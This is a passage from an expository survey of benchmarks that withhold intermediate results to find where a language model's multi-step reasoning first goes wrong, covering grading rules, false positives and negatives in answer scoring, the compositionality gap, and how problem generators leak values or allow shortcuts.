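# Benchmarks that withhold intermediate results to find where a language model's reasoning first goes wrong

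## Reasoning chains, intermediate results and the first wrong step

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the responses. Most reasoning benchmarks use final-answer scoring, which marks only whether the final answer matches the key. Some benchmarks also mark the working. Their problems take many steps, and later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. The grader has the correct result of every step, but the model is not given these results. When the final answer is wrong, the grader can find the first wrong step in the response. Researchers have built such benchmarks in arithmetic, mathematics, chemistry and factual question answering.

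*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes the query, which is everything the model receives, from the model's final answer. The reasoning trace, or reasoning chain, is the sequence of steps the model writes between the two. The boundaries between steps are partly a convention. Some graders split the trace at every sentence and others at every blank line, and models trained on differently formatted text divide their reasoning differently.

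A grader can examine a reasoning chain because it is text, but cannot examine anything the model computes without writing it down. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "externalized reasoning" to mean that a system produces its intermediate steps in a form an observer can inspect, check or reuse.

An intermediate result is a value or conclusion, other than the final answer, that a later step needs. For one question in *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a set of four-step factual questions, a model must name a political party in the country of the playwright who wrote *Candida*. The party was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of ways to choose three people from seven. The intermediate results are Bernard Shaw, Ireland and 35, and the answer is Fine Gael. The last step uses Ireland and 35 directly, while Shaw is needed only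 to find Ireland. Because 35 doesn't depend on Shaw or Ireland, a model can get the playwright wrong and still calculate 35 correctly.

The dataset stores Shaw, Ireland and 35 alongside the question as reference values. A reference value is withheld when the grader has it but the model being tested does not.

### Two runs through one procedure

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on generated arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. The prompt gives the model the whole procedure and two inputs, and tells it to write the value of each variable as it goes. A short program runs the same procedure and saves every value for the grader. The table illustrates the remaining terms with one of the paper's five-step procedures, using the inputs S1 = 4 and S2 = 2, followed by two imaginary responses.

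| Step | Rule | Reference value | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | S1 + S2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| S4 | S3 − S2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| S5 | S4 ÷ S2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| S6 | S5 × S3 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| S7 | S6 − S4 | 8 | 14 | 8 |

In run A, the model makes its only mistake at S5, where it divides 4 by 2 and writes 3. S5 is the first divergence, the earliest step at which the chain leaves the correct path. S6 (3 × 6 = 18) and S7 (18 − 4 = 14) are locally valid steps, because they follow correctly from what the model had already written. Their values are propagated errors, meaning they are wrong only because an earlier result was wrong.

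Run B begins with the same slip. The model then multiplies by S4 instead of S3 and gets 3 × 4 = 12, which happens to be the reference value. The last subtraction gives the correct answer, 8, so the response receives full marks under final-answer scoring despite its two mistakes.

A comparison with the reference values would catch only one of those mistakes, since S6 matches its reference value. To catch the other, the grader has to redo the step with the model's own numbers and find that 3 × 6 is not 12. Panda and colleagues run both checks, and they record the use of a wrong operand as a separate type of error. In a similar check, *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) calls an intermediate state "anchored" if it is correct given the states and operations that the model wrote before it.

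Grading rules differ on whether S6 and S7 in run A count as errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) includes a grading prompt that does not count valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result as an error. The prompt in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) counts any step that rests on an error as incorrect. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) take a position between these two in *AudioProcessBench*, a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings. They mark a later step wrong only if it introduces a new error, adopts the old one as a factual premise or actively reinforces it. It is not obvious how that rule would treat S6, which is locally valid but takes the false value 3 as its premise.

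These choices change the count a good deal:

- Comparison with the reference values finds three wrong steps in run A and one in run B.
- The local check finds one in run A and two in run B.
- The rule that carries errors forward finds three in each, and in run B it condemns S7 even though S7 has the right value.

However, each of these counts begins at S5. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of annotated solutions to mathematics problems, requires only the earliest error to be identified, because it is debatable whether later steps count as correct. The position of the first wrong step is also a simple measure of how far a model got. Both runs complete two of the five steps before reaching S5, so the correct prefix is 40 percent.

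In a fixed procedure, the first divergence is the first value that differs from the reference. But most mathematics problems can be solved in more than one way. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) use the equation 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The usual solution first subtracts 2x from both sides, giving 2x + 7 = −5. Another first doubles both sides, giving 8x + 14 = 4x − 10. Both end at x = −6. A grader who compared the second solution with the first line by line would wrongly report an error at the first step. So outside fixed procedures, the first divergence is the earliest step at which a chain departs from every correct solution, and one stored solution is not enough to find it.

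### What the grader would lose by giving a value away

If the prompt had stated that S5 is 2, the model in run A would have computed 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 4 = 8 and earned full marks. The response would not have contained the faulty division, because the model would not have had to divide. A correct S5 in the response would have shown only that the model could copy a number from its prompt.

In Run B, if the model still used S4 in place of S3, it would compute 2 × 4 = 8 and reach a different final answer, 4. The supplied value would hide the division error but expose the operand error, because the two mistakes could no longer cancel. Running a test both ways is therefore useful, as long as the two sets of results are kept separate.

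*ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses both carried and supplied runs on competition-level chemistry problems, each a chain of subquestions. In the carried run, the model answers the subquestions in order and sees its own earlier answers, but never the standard results or the marking scheme. A wrong molecular structure in an early answer therefore remains in view to the end. In the supplied run, the model answers each subquestion in isolation and receives the standard result of the one before it. Some marking schemes contain images, such as reference answers and scoring diagrams. Guo and colleagues keep these out of the model's input in every mode because they can reveal intermediate results.

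### From the compositionality gap to labelled steps

Testing the parts of a problem separately from the whole predates these benchmarks. In 2022 Press and co-authors tested the GPT-3 family of models on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts that required two pieces of knowledge in a row, or two "hops". The models often answered each hop correctly on its own but failed the combined question, a pattern Press and co-authors called the compositionality gap.

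*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) writes the combined question as g(f(x)). If x is a book, for example, f gives its author and g gives the author's year of birth. The paper reports how often a model gets the combined question wrong when it gets every hop right. On four such tasks, this error rate fell from 72 percent for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 percent for the largest. It was also lower for models trained to reason at length than for their ordinary counterparts, at 18 percent for o4-mini against 49 percent for GPT-4o, and 31 percent for DeepSeek-R1 against 41 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

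Those are older models, but the gap is easy to reproduce in small ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports on three models of one to two billion parameters and 20 two-hop chains. Each model answered at least 19 of the 20 questions correctly for each hop on its own, but only 11 to 14 of the 20 combined questions. A typical wrong answer was the intermediate result, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

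The gap is widest when the model must answer without writing intermediate steps. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models of up to eight billion parameters gave a stated birth year correctly at least 99 percent of the time. The two-hop version gave three people's birth years, matched each of three other people to someone born in the same year, and required the birth year of one of those others immediately. No model reliably beat the 33 percent expected from guessing.

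In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out that one correct answer to a sub-question does not show that the model has stable access to the fact. They therefore required consistent answers across several paraphrases of each fact, which removed 15 to 44 percent of the cases that the older method would have counted. Even after this filtering, three models that knew nearly the same share of the facts, between 88 and 90 percent, failed 0, 12 and 47 percent of the remaining two-fact questions. When the models could write out their reasoning, failures fell to between a fifth and a third of their former level.

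The compositionality gap shows that a model can answer the sub-questions of a problem correctly but fail to combine the answers. Because the sub-questions are asked separately, the gap cannot show what happened in a particular failed attempt. When models write out their steps, a grader can mark the attempt itself, and researchers began to label individual steps. One such dataset, PRM800K (2023), contains human judgements on the steps of mathematics solutions written by a model.

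### Testing solvers and testing error-finders

Step labels are used in two easily confused kinds of benchmark. In a solver benchmark, the model receives a problem and writes its own reasoning chain, and the grader looks for where that model goes wrong. *Omanic*, *ChemArgus* and the arithmetic procedures are solver benchmarks. In an error-finder benchmark, the model receives a problem with someone else's solution and must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Lee and Hockenmaier call this meta-evaluation because it tests the evaluator.

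The five-step procedure can test either a solver or an error-finder. A solver gets the rules and the two inputs, and the grader withholds the values. An error-finder gets the rules, the inputs and the finished run A, including its values 6, 4, 3, 18 and 14, and the grader withholds the label "S5". Run B is a harder test because an error-finder that checks only the last line will report no error.

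Skill at solving problems does not guarantee skill at finding errors in solutions. Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models as critics of reasoning about audio and found that accuracy in answering the questions did not fully predict skill in criticising the answers. Mazdarani and Toxtli tested error-finding on linear equations no harder than the one above. GPT-OSS 20B correctly located the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 98 percent of conventional solutions but only 24 percent of solutions that took valid but unusual steps, such as doubling both sides. It and two other models rejected between 76 and 85 percent of the unusual solutions that contained no mistake, which suggests that they judged solutions more by familiarity than by validity.

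Training a model to judge solutions can also make it better at locating errors. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ProcessBench. The version trained to think at length scored 60.3 out of 100 at locating errors, slightly below the ordinary version's 63.8. They then trained the long-thinking version on 3,200 solutions, rewarding it for correctly judging whether a solution as a whole was right, and its score rose to 85.2.

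The two kinds of benchmark overlap, because many solver benchmarks rely on an error-finder to mark solutions. A program can check a division but not an explanation of a reaction mechanism, so Guo and colleagues use a judge, a language model that grades another model's work, for such explanations. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* likewise uses Claude Opus 5.5 to identify the first wrong step in each mathematics solution. If a judge rejects valid but unfamiliar steps, as the models in *Beyond the Answer Key* did, it will report first errors in chains that have none, and these will be counted against the solver.

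## What a final answer can and cannot show

Suppose two models each attempt 1,000 problems of ten steps, and each gets about 600 right. Model A has a step error rate of 5 percent throughout: whenever its earlier steps are right, it gets the next one wrong one time in twenty. Its chance of getting through all ten steps is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Model B gets step 2 wrong on 40 percent of problems and never makes a mistake anywhere else, so it also scores 60 percent. (This assumes that any wrong step ruins the answer. In practice errors sometimes cancel or never reach it.)

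The two models have the same score, but their first errors are distributed very differently. Model A's 401 failures are spread along the whole chain, from 50 that begin at step 1 to about 32 that begin at step 10. Model B's 400 failures all begin at step 2. The table gives each model's score, in percent, after various changes.

| Change | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| Step 2 always right | 63 | 100 |
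| Step 7 always right | 63 | 60 |
| Half the error rate at every step | 78 | 80 |
| Ten more steps like step 10 | 36 | 60 |

A tool that performs step 2 fixes model B's errors but barely helps model A. The last row matters for predicting performance on harder problems, because two models that tie on ten-step problems are 24 points apart on twenty-step problems.

Repeated attempts may also help one model more than the other. If model A's errors are random, it will get most problems right on most tries, and a majority vote over many tries will usually pick the right answer. If model B fails the same 400 problems every time, perhaps because it doesn't know a formula, voting won't help. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction between random and systematic error in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, and hypothesize that a repair works best when it matches the kind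 of error.

*MedCalc-Bench* (2024), for example, asks a model to read a patient note and work out a clinical score, such as an estimate of kidney function. The model has to recall the right formula, take the right values from the note and do the arithmetic. *MedCalc-Bench* assigns each failure to its earliest error, because a model with the wrong formula will usually look for the wrong values too.

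*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers these questions by looking up the formula and leaving the arithmetic to a Python program. The full system scored 64.7 percent. Removing either tool raised the share of failures that began at the step it handled. Without the lookup, the score fell to 25.6 percent, and the share of failures that began with the formula rose from 21 to 72 percent. Without Python, the score fell to 53.1 percent, and the share that began with the arithmetic rose from 3 to 32 percent.

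Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, put the formula in the prompt, and GLM-4.6V's score on 1,100 questions rose from 51.9 to 81.5 percent. The model had made many of its original errors because it did not recall the formulas, although its score could easily have been mistaken for evidence of weak clinical reasoning.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A final-answer mark can also mislead about a single response. For example, a response can earn the mark even though its reasoning is wrong, which is called a false positive. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of automatic graders, that whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose of the score. It doesn't matter to a user who only needs the answer, but a researcher who treats the score as evidence of sound reasoning may be badly wrong.

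In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on 146 olympiad problems that ask for a final answer. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for correct results. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience read the solutions, using the official ones for reference. They marked the reasoning correct only if every step followed from the problem and earlier steps. Different annotators reviewed each label over three rounds.

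| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning (high-school olympiads) | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models answered 80 percent of the problems correctly, but only 49.6 percent of those correct answers had sound reasoning behind them. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems did.

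This is a demanding standard. A solver who tries a few small cases, spots the pattern and states the general answer fails it, even if every number is correct. Guo, Yang and colleagues attribute 34 percent of the flawed solutions in the full dataset, which also contains proof problems, to guessing and 60 percent to logical fallacies. The zero is less surprising given that Olympiad answers are often much easier to guess than to prove. Also, 13 is a small number, and both models date from early 2025. The study shows that a right answer is poor evidence of a proof, but not how often a model writes down a wrong intermediate value and still reaches the right result. That also happens, for instance in the arithmetic procedures of Panda and colleagues.

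Wang and colleagues looked for false positives in medicine. They had a judge check the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer separately, and passed a response only if all four were right. GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7 to 43.6 percent.

Some of that drop comes from the new test's stricter numerical tolerance rather than from bad reasoning. The original benchmark accepts any result within 5 percent of the reference, so if the reference is 10.65, it accepts anything from about 10.12 to 11.18. The new test allows an error of only 0.005 in an answer given to two decimal places. On a sample of 46 questions, the judge agreed with medical experts on 78 percent of extractions and 88 to 98 percent of the other checks, while the experts agreed with each other on 85 to 96 percent.

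Models also get lower step scores than answer scores on *ReasoningMath-Plus*, a set of 150 mathematics problems. For each problem, *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) supplies a "skeleton" of two to ten assertions that any correct solution needs. Gemini 3 Pro judges each step of a response valid or invalid by comparing it with the skeleton. The best model's answer score was 5.8 out of 10, and the best step score was 4.89.

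The comparison is less damning than it looks, because of how the step score works:

- The starting score is ten times the share of valid steps.
- A response loses up to 3 points if its length differs from the reference. One that is 50 percent longer already loses all 3.
- It loses up to 5 more for its first error, with the largest deduction for an error at step 1.

A ten-step response to a problem with a five-step reference solution scores 7 if every step is valid, because it loses 3 points for length. If only the first step is wrong, it starts with 9, loses 3 for length and 5 for the early error, and ends with 1. Together, the two deductions lowered the models' average step scores by between 2.7 and 3.2 points. Without them, the top step score would have been at least 7.5, well above any model's answer score. The gap between step scores and answer scores therefore reflects the penalties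 at least as much as the reasoning.

In the same work, 66 of 996 responses with right answers, or 6.6 percent, had step scores of 3 or less. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues call these lucky guesses, though the example above shows that a long response with a single early slip can also score this low. The scores correlated with human scores at 0.64, which is useful but far from exact. The judge agreed with people better when it had only the problem and the correct answer than when it also had the skeleton, which may have led it to mark down valid solutions that took another route.

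The 6.6 percent here and the 50.4 percent in the olympiad study are consistent because the first counts responses with very low scores, while the second counts every response with a gap in the argument. Any estimate of how often right answers follow bad reasoning depends on what the grader counts as bad.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested three model judges on 720 mathematics solutions and on copies with planted errors. The judges accepted 90 to 98 percent of the unedited solutions, and planting a reasoning error while keeping the correct final answer barely changed these rates. Replacing only the final number cut acceptance to 18, 34 and 71 percent. When the wrong value also appeared throughout the reasoning, two of the judges accepted more solutions than when only the final number was wrong. The judges seem to have relied heavily on the final answer, and judges like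 these would miss many solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

Human review avoids this problem but takes a lot of time. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) divides the work between a model and human annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro first read 680 responses to competition questions and drafted a list of ways flawed reasoning can reach a right answer. The annotators then decided whether each response was a false positive and, if so, which type, adding any types missing from the list.

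### Sound reasoning that gets no marks

The opposite error is a false negative, where the grading program marks a response wrong even though its reasoning and answer are right. This usually happens because the program fails to find the final answer in the text or to recognize that it matches the key.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) used three rules for extracting the final answer to grade the same set of Qwen3-8B responses to 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. Taking the last number in the response gave a score of 90.4 percent, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.9 percent. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign, gave 54.6 percent because it often picked up an intermediate result instead of the final answer.

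Length limits cause a similar problem. When Verma limited the same model to 256 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per response, 59 percent of the responses were cut off and the model scored 51.6 percent. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.2 percent. An unfinished response may contain no wrong step, but final-answer scoring counts it the same as any other failure.

Even when the program finds the right text, it may fail to match it to the answer key. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that a rule-based checker can reject, such as "f(x)=2x" when the key has a space between the 2 and the x, or "∞" when the key has "+∞". Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected responses in that study were correct.

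Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. One checker in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) accepted almost no wrong answers on four mathematics datasets but recognised only 86 to 95 percent of the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that such checkers recognised only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers to general science questions.

*General-Reasoner* (2025) reports a still lower figure, with a rule-based checker accepting 22 percent of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash considered correct. Lists and free text had the most rejections. Some of the rejected answers may have been wrong, since model judges tend to be too generous. Still, a low score from a rule-based checker may reflect notation more than reasoning, particularly outside mathematics.

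The answer key is sometimes wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the programs behind *MedCalc-Bench*, several of which affected the reference answers. One misspelt variable name gave every patient with liver disease zero points for that condition, so a model that added the points correctly would be marked wrong. Wang and colleagues removed 108 of the benchmark's 1,048 questions as faulty or out of date before starting their study.

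Scoring individual steps makes grading errors easier to spot. If every step of a finished response is right but the answer gets no credit, the error is probably in the extraction rule, the tolerance or the answer key.

### Why benchmarks still score answers

There is still a strong practical case for final-answer scoring. Once the answer key exists, scoring takes little work and no human reader, and every model faces the same test however it solves the problem. Step-level evaluation takes far more work. For *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a set of 449 university homework and exam problems called CFE-Bench, 17 experts spent 945 hours screening, correcting and checking the problems and their step-by-step solutions, or about two hours for each problem kept.

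Answers are also easier to grade reliably than whole solutions. Each problem in CFE-Bench has one or more target variables, such as a distance, each with a description and a correct value. A small GPT model extracts these values from the response and compares them with the key, and the response passes only if all of them match. Gao and colleagues checked this method against expert marks on 305 responses and found about six mistakes, including one or two false positives. When the same grader compared the full response with the full reference solution, it made about 31 mistakes, including about 20 false positives. Apparently, a grader can miss a wrong final result when the solution is fluent and has many correct steps.

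Answers and reasoning also tend to go wrong together. In *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, Xu, Diao and colleagues collected five responses per question from several older models across eight datasets. They tried to predict wrong answers, first from how well the five answers agreed, then also from contradictions between the reasoning chains. Adding the chains improved detection by an average of 5.1 points in F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed errors against false alarms. This evidence is indirect, because chains can agree with one another and all be wrong. But it fits the expectation that better answer scores usually mean better reasoning steps, and that link may be enough for ranking models.

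For formal proofs, a single pass-or-fail result can also cover the reasoning, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. However, the problem must first be translated into formal language, and the statement Lean checks may not match what the problem's author had in mind. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that are trivially true and others that are impossible to prove.

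### Solving the parts and failing the whole

Even an accurate grade doesn't show why a model failed. Gao and colleagues broke the instructors' solutions into sub-questions, each with its own answer. A language model proposed the breakdown and human annotators checked it. The researchers then took the problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed and asked it one sub-question at a time, supplying the correct answers to all the earlier ones. Its average accuracy was roughly 80 to 90 percent at most positions in the chain.

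Gao and colleagues also asked the model for the final answer again, giving it different kinds of help. A list of sub-questions helped less than the same list with answers, and the difference was largest around the middle of the solution. A single sub-question with its answer could help nearly as much as a long list of sub-questions without answers. They conclude that the model can usually carry out individual steps but struggles to derive correct intermediate results and retain them over a long solution.

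The help experiments support the point about intermediate results, but the sub-question scores are weaker evidence that individual steps are not the problem. The reference solutions to the text problems the model failed were about 11 steps long. A model with 90 percent accuracy per step would get all 11 steps right only 31 percent of the time, and one with 80 percent accuracy only 9 percent. Ordinary slips on single steps at those rates, as in model A, would be enough to explain most of the failures.

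The averages fit model B as well. If a model always failed one step out of 11 and got the other ten right, its average would be 91 percent. If the failed step came at a different place in each problem, the average at every position would still be high. To tell the two patterns apart, a researcher would need separate results for each problem, including the step where the model's own attempt first went wrong.

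## Building problems whose intermediate values must be computed

A grader can find a model's first wrong step only if the model had to take the steps. If the model could copy a value from the prompt, guess it or skip it, a correct value is weak evidence that the model computed it, and a wrong one may not affect the answer. The people who write the problems have to prevent this. The arithmetic procedures of Panda and colleagues are a useful example because they are simple enough to check by hand, and so are their shortcomings.

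### Making each step depend on an earlier one

In a ten-step problem, the steps form a chain, and each takes its input from earlier results. Ten separate sums don't form a chain, because a mistake in one doesn't affect the other nine. The first wrong step is then just whichever wrong sum is listed first.

Panda and colleagues start every chain with two inputs, S1 = x and S2 = y, and add them to get S3. Every later step follows one rule:

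S_t = S_i op S_j

Here op is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and S_i and S_j are two different earlier values. The generator picks these values at random from S2 and the last k values computed after the inputs, where k is called the look-back. With a look-back of 3, for example, S10 can use any two of S2, S7, S8 and S9. With a look-back of 1, the only choices are S2 and the value just before, so each step has to use both.

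The procedures have from 5 to 95 steps, in increments of 10. Look-back 1 has a dataset for each of the four operations and one that mixes them, while look-backs 2 to 7 have only a mixed dataset each. Each of these comes in five versions with different kinds of input, from decimals between 0 and 1 to whole numbers between 10 and 100, for a total of 55 datasets of 1,000 problems each.

A longer look-back makes the model search further back for its inputs, but it also allows some steps to go unused. At look-back 2, the generator picks two values from a list of three, and a third of the time it leaves out the most recent one. As a result, about one step in seven of a long procedure has no effect on the answer. In one of the published examples, S6 is 1 and no later step uses it, so a model could get S6 wrong and still reach the right answer. A generator could prevent this by tracing each procedure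 back from its answer and discarding any procedure with unused steps.

Unused steps can also be deliberate. *nocot-bench* (Nanda, 2026) tests what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Its catalogue of tasks, *The NCRI domains*, includes one in which the model applies a list of edits to a settings file and reports one final value. In an easy example, only three of the nine edits affect that value, and part of the task is to work out which three. This is a reasonable test, but the chain has only three steps.

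### Closing off shortcuts

Even when every step depends on the one before, the steps may cancel. The procedure behind runs A and B adds y to x and then subtracts it, so S4 is x. The whole procedure reduces to x² ÷ y, which is 8 for inputs of 4 and 2. The sample procedure in Panda and colleagues' published prompt reduces to x × y. The example with the unused step always returns x.

Longer procedures can have shortcuts too. At look-back 1, an addition procedure adds y at every step, so the answer after 95 steps is x + 95y. A multiplication procedure of the same length gives (x + y) × y^94. In the mixtures at look-back 1, about one step in six undoes the step before it, for example by subtracting the y the model just added.

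The prompt includes an instruction not to "reinterpret or optimize steps". Checking the written values would reveal whether a model did so anyway, but scoring only the final answer would not. A safer design would use a new number in each step, so that fewer steps cancel, and exclude any procedure that simplifies to a short formula.

Shortcuts can be much harder to spot than these. One task in *nocot-bench* lists dozens of sums and asks which result occurs most often. The generator never let a wrong candidate occur more than twice, so a solver could stop at the first result it saw three times. Nanda rebuilt some of the items to remove this pattern. Another task states distances between markers on a trail and asks the solver to correct the one that doesn't fit. It was meant to require comparing all the statements, but finding three that contradict each other is often enough. This shortcut works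 more often on longer problems than on shorter ones, so adding statements gives the solver more to read without reliably requiring more reasoning.

### Making values hard to guess

A model that makes a mistake partway through a chain can still guess the final answer if only a few answers are plausible. One arithmetic task in *nocot-bench* keeps every value between 1 and 20. In the task's hardest standard set, 4 of the 14 problems have the same answer, so a model that always gave that answer would score 29 percent.

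Nanda allows for this with a "chance floor", c, the score available from always giving the most common answer. The model's expected score is

c + (1 − c) × p

where p rises with the model's ability and falls with the difficulty of the problems. With a floor of 0.29, a model with a p of one half is expected to score about 64 percent. The correction works for averages, but it can't identify which of the right answers were guesses.

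Marking every value makes guessing much less of a problem. If each value is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20, the chance of guessing six in a row is one in 64 million.

### Operations that absorb errors

Some operations give the same output for different inputs. If one of them follows a mistake, the values from that step on can be correct even though the model never fixed the mistake.

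| Operation | Correct value | Wrong value | Result from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Halve, rounding up | 18 | 17 | 9 |
| Keep the remainder after dividing by 20 | 47 | 67 | 7 |
| Is it more than 10? | 14 | 19 | Yes |

The second row comes from a twelve-step problem in *nocot-bench*. The correct value after seven steps is 18, and the eighth step halves it, rounding up. A model that had wrongly reached 17 would also get 9, and if it made no other mistake, it would finish with the correct answer, 7. Comparing its intermediate values with the reference values would still reveal the error. But anyone studying what happens to errors would see this one disappear after a single step because of the rounding, which has nothing to do with the model.

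Panda and colleagues' procedures are fairly safe from this at look-back 1. If y is not zero, adding y to a value, subtracting y from it, or multiplying or dividing it by y always turns different values into different results. So does subtracting the value from y or dividing y by the value. One wrong value followed by correct arithmetic therefore gives a wrong answer.

When a step can use values from earlier than the previous step, an error can cancel out. For example, if S6 = S5 + S2 and S7 = S6 − S5, then S7 equals S2 even if the model got S5 wrong.

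Grading rules can also hide errors. Panda and colleagues round answers to three decimal places before comparing them, so if the correct answer is 0.0001, both 0.0004 and 0 pass. Some of their division problems have answers as small as 10^−44, and an answer of 0 would pass on those too.

### When the answer is only true or false

A yes-or-no question hides the most intermediate errors, since one of its two possible answers is right. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, give models rules such as "if X0 then X1" and "if X1 then X2", state that X0 holds, and ask whether the last item in the chain is true. The chain lengths double from 1 link up to 128. The model may answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and the grader checks only that word.

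The test covered sixteen open-weight models, with 20 problems for most chain lengths. Islam and colleagues define a model's breaking point as the shortest chain on which its accuracy falls below 95 percent. Only two models had a breaking point, both at 128 links, where they scored 70 and 85 percent.

However, the correct answer to every problem is "True", so a model could score 100 percent without following any links. All seven models not trained for extended reasoning scored 100 percent at 128 links, even though their responses were limited to 128 tokens, too few to write out the chain.

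Results from another part of the benchmark suggest that a preference for "True" matters. There, one premise contradicts the chain, and the correct label is "Indeterminate". The same seven models scored between 0 and 0.3 percent, usually by answering "True" again. They may have missed the contradiction, or not known what the label was for, because the prompt does not explain it. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the test needs a better balance of correct answers.

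Removing one link from half the chains would help, because always answering "True" would then be wrong half the time. But even this balanced version would show only the chain length at which accuracy falls, not whether a model that fails at 128 links went wrong at the third or the hundredth. Finding the first error would require the model to name each item as it reached it and the grader to check the names.

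### Keeping the values out of the prompt

Prompts can reveal more than their writers intend. In early versions of their benchmark, Islam and colleagues labelled the items A, B, C and so on, which revealed the order of the chain, so they switched to random labels. Diagrams can also reveal too much, so *ChemArgus* does not show the model the ones in its marking schemes.

Even an example of the answer format can interfere with a model's answer. Panda and colleagues use 42 as the example in their prompt, and in one published response to a problem whose correct answer was 8, Olmo 3 7B wrote 42.

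Multiple-choice options leak more information, because a model can work backwards from them or rule some out. *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (Yan, Sawada and Goyal, 2025) withholds the options until the model has answered in its own words. A second stage receives that response and the options, but not the question, and picks the option that best fits the response. The first prompt forbids the model from restating the question, because a copy in the response would let the second stage solve the problem from scratch.

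On 198 graduate-level science questions, this reduced the score of Phi-4, the strongest of the six smaller models compared, from 58.1 to 51.5 percent. It raised the score of the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, from 20.7 percent, which is below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, to 31.8 percent. Yan and colleagues attribute gains like this to fewer formatting failures and better reasoning, so the change in a model's score does not measure only how much the options had helped it.

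### Hiding one step of a finished proof

A test can also deliberately show the model nearly all of a solution. *Mask-Proof* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes proofs from recent mathematics papers, hides one formula in each and asks the model to restore it. The model sees the theorem, any definitions it needs and the rest of the proof, including what comes after the gap. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, judges whether the restored formula is equivalent to the original. Its verdicts matched those of experts on 96.8 percent of 1,273 responses.

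The benchmark has 292 such problems, and Zhang and colleagues tested 17 models four times on each. GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 63.3 percent, and Qwen3-14B had the lowest, 8.1 percent.

These scores depend heavily on which formula is hidden. The pipeline uses an AI agent to pick steps that require actual inference, but when Zhang and colleagues hid formulas at random, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 29.0 to 74.4 percent. The score of the version that reasons at length rose from 49.2 to 74.0 percent, so its advantage disappeared. In a separate analysis of 30 proofs, they judged that models could restore 78 percent of algebraic manipulations by a shortcut, compared with 53 percent of steps that apply a lemma or theorem.

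The text after the gap can also contain the answer. In one example, the hidden formula is a pair of 3 × 3 matrices, and later lines of the proof give all but two of the entries. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode still got the sign of one of the given entries wrong. To measure the overall effect, Zhang and colleagues removed nearly everything after the gap for a subset of problems. One Qwen3 model's score hardly changed, from 23.8 to 23.1 percent, while its reasoning version's score fell from 24.4 to 20.8 percent. Later lines therefore account for only a small part of the scores, though they may determine whether a model solves a particular problem.

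*Mask-Proof* tests each hidden step on its own. The model never has to build on its own earlier work, so a mistake cannot spread, and the benchmark cannot show where the model's own proof would first have gone wrong. Its scores also cannot predict success on a whole proof, because the hidden steps are harder than most.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) comes a little closer by hiding between 30 and 90 percent of the eligible formulas, rule names and other items in a formal proof. The model has to fill all the gaps consistently, so one wrong entry can affect others. But it can fill them in any order and use whatever is still visible on either side of each gap. For instance, if the proof considers the cases "A" and "not A", the opening assumption of the second case is obvious from the structure.

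### Getting the model to write each value

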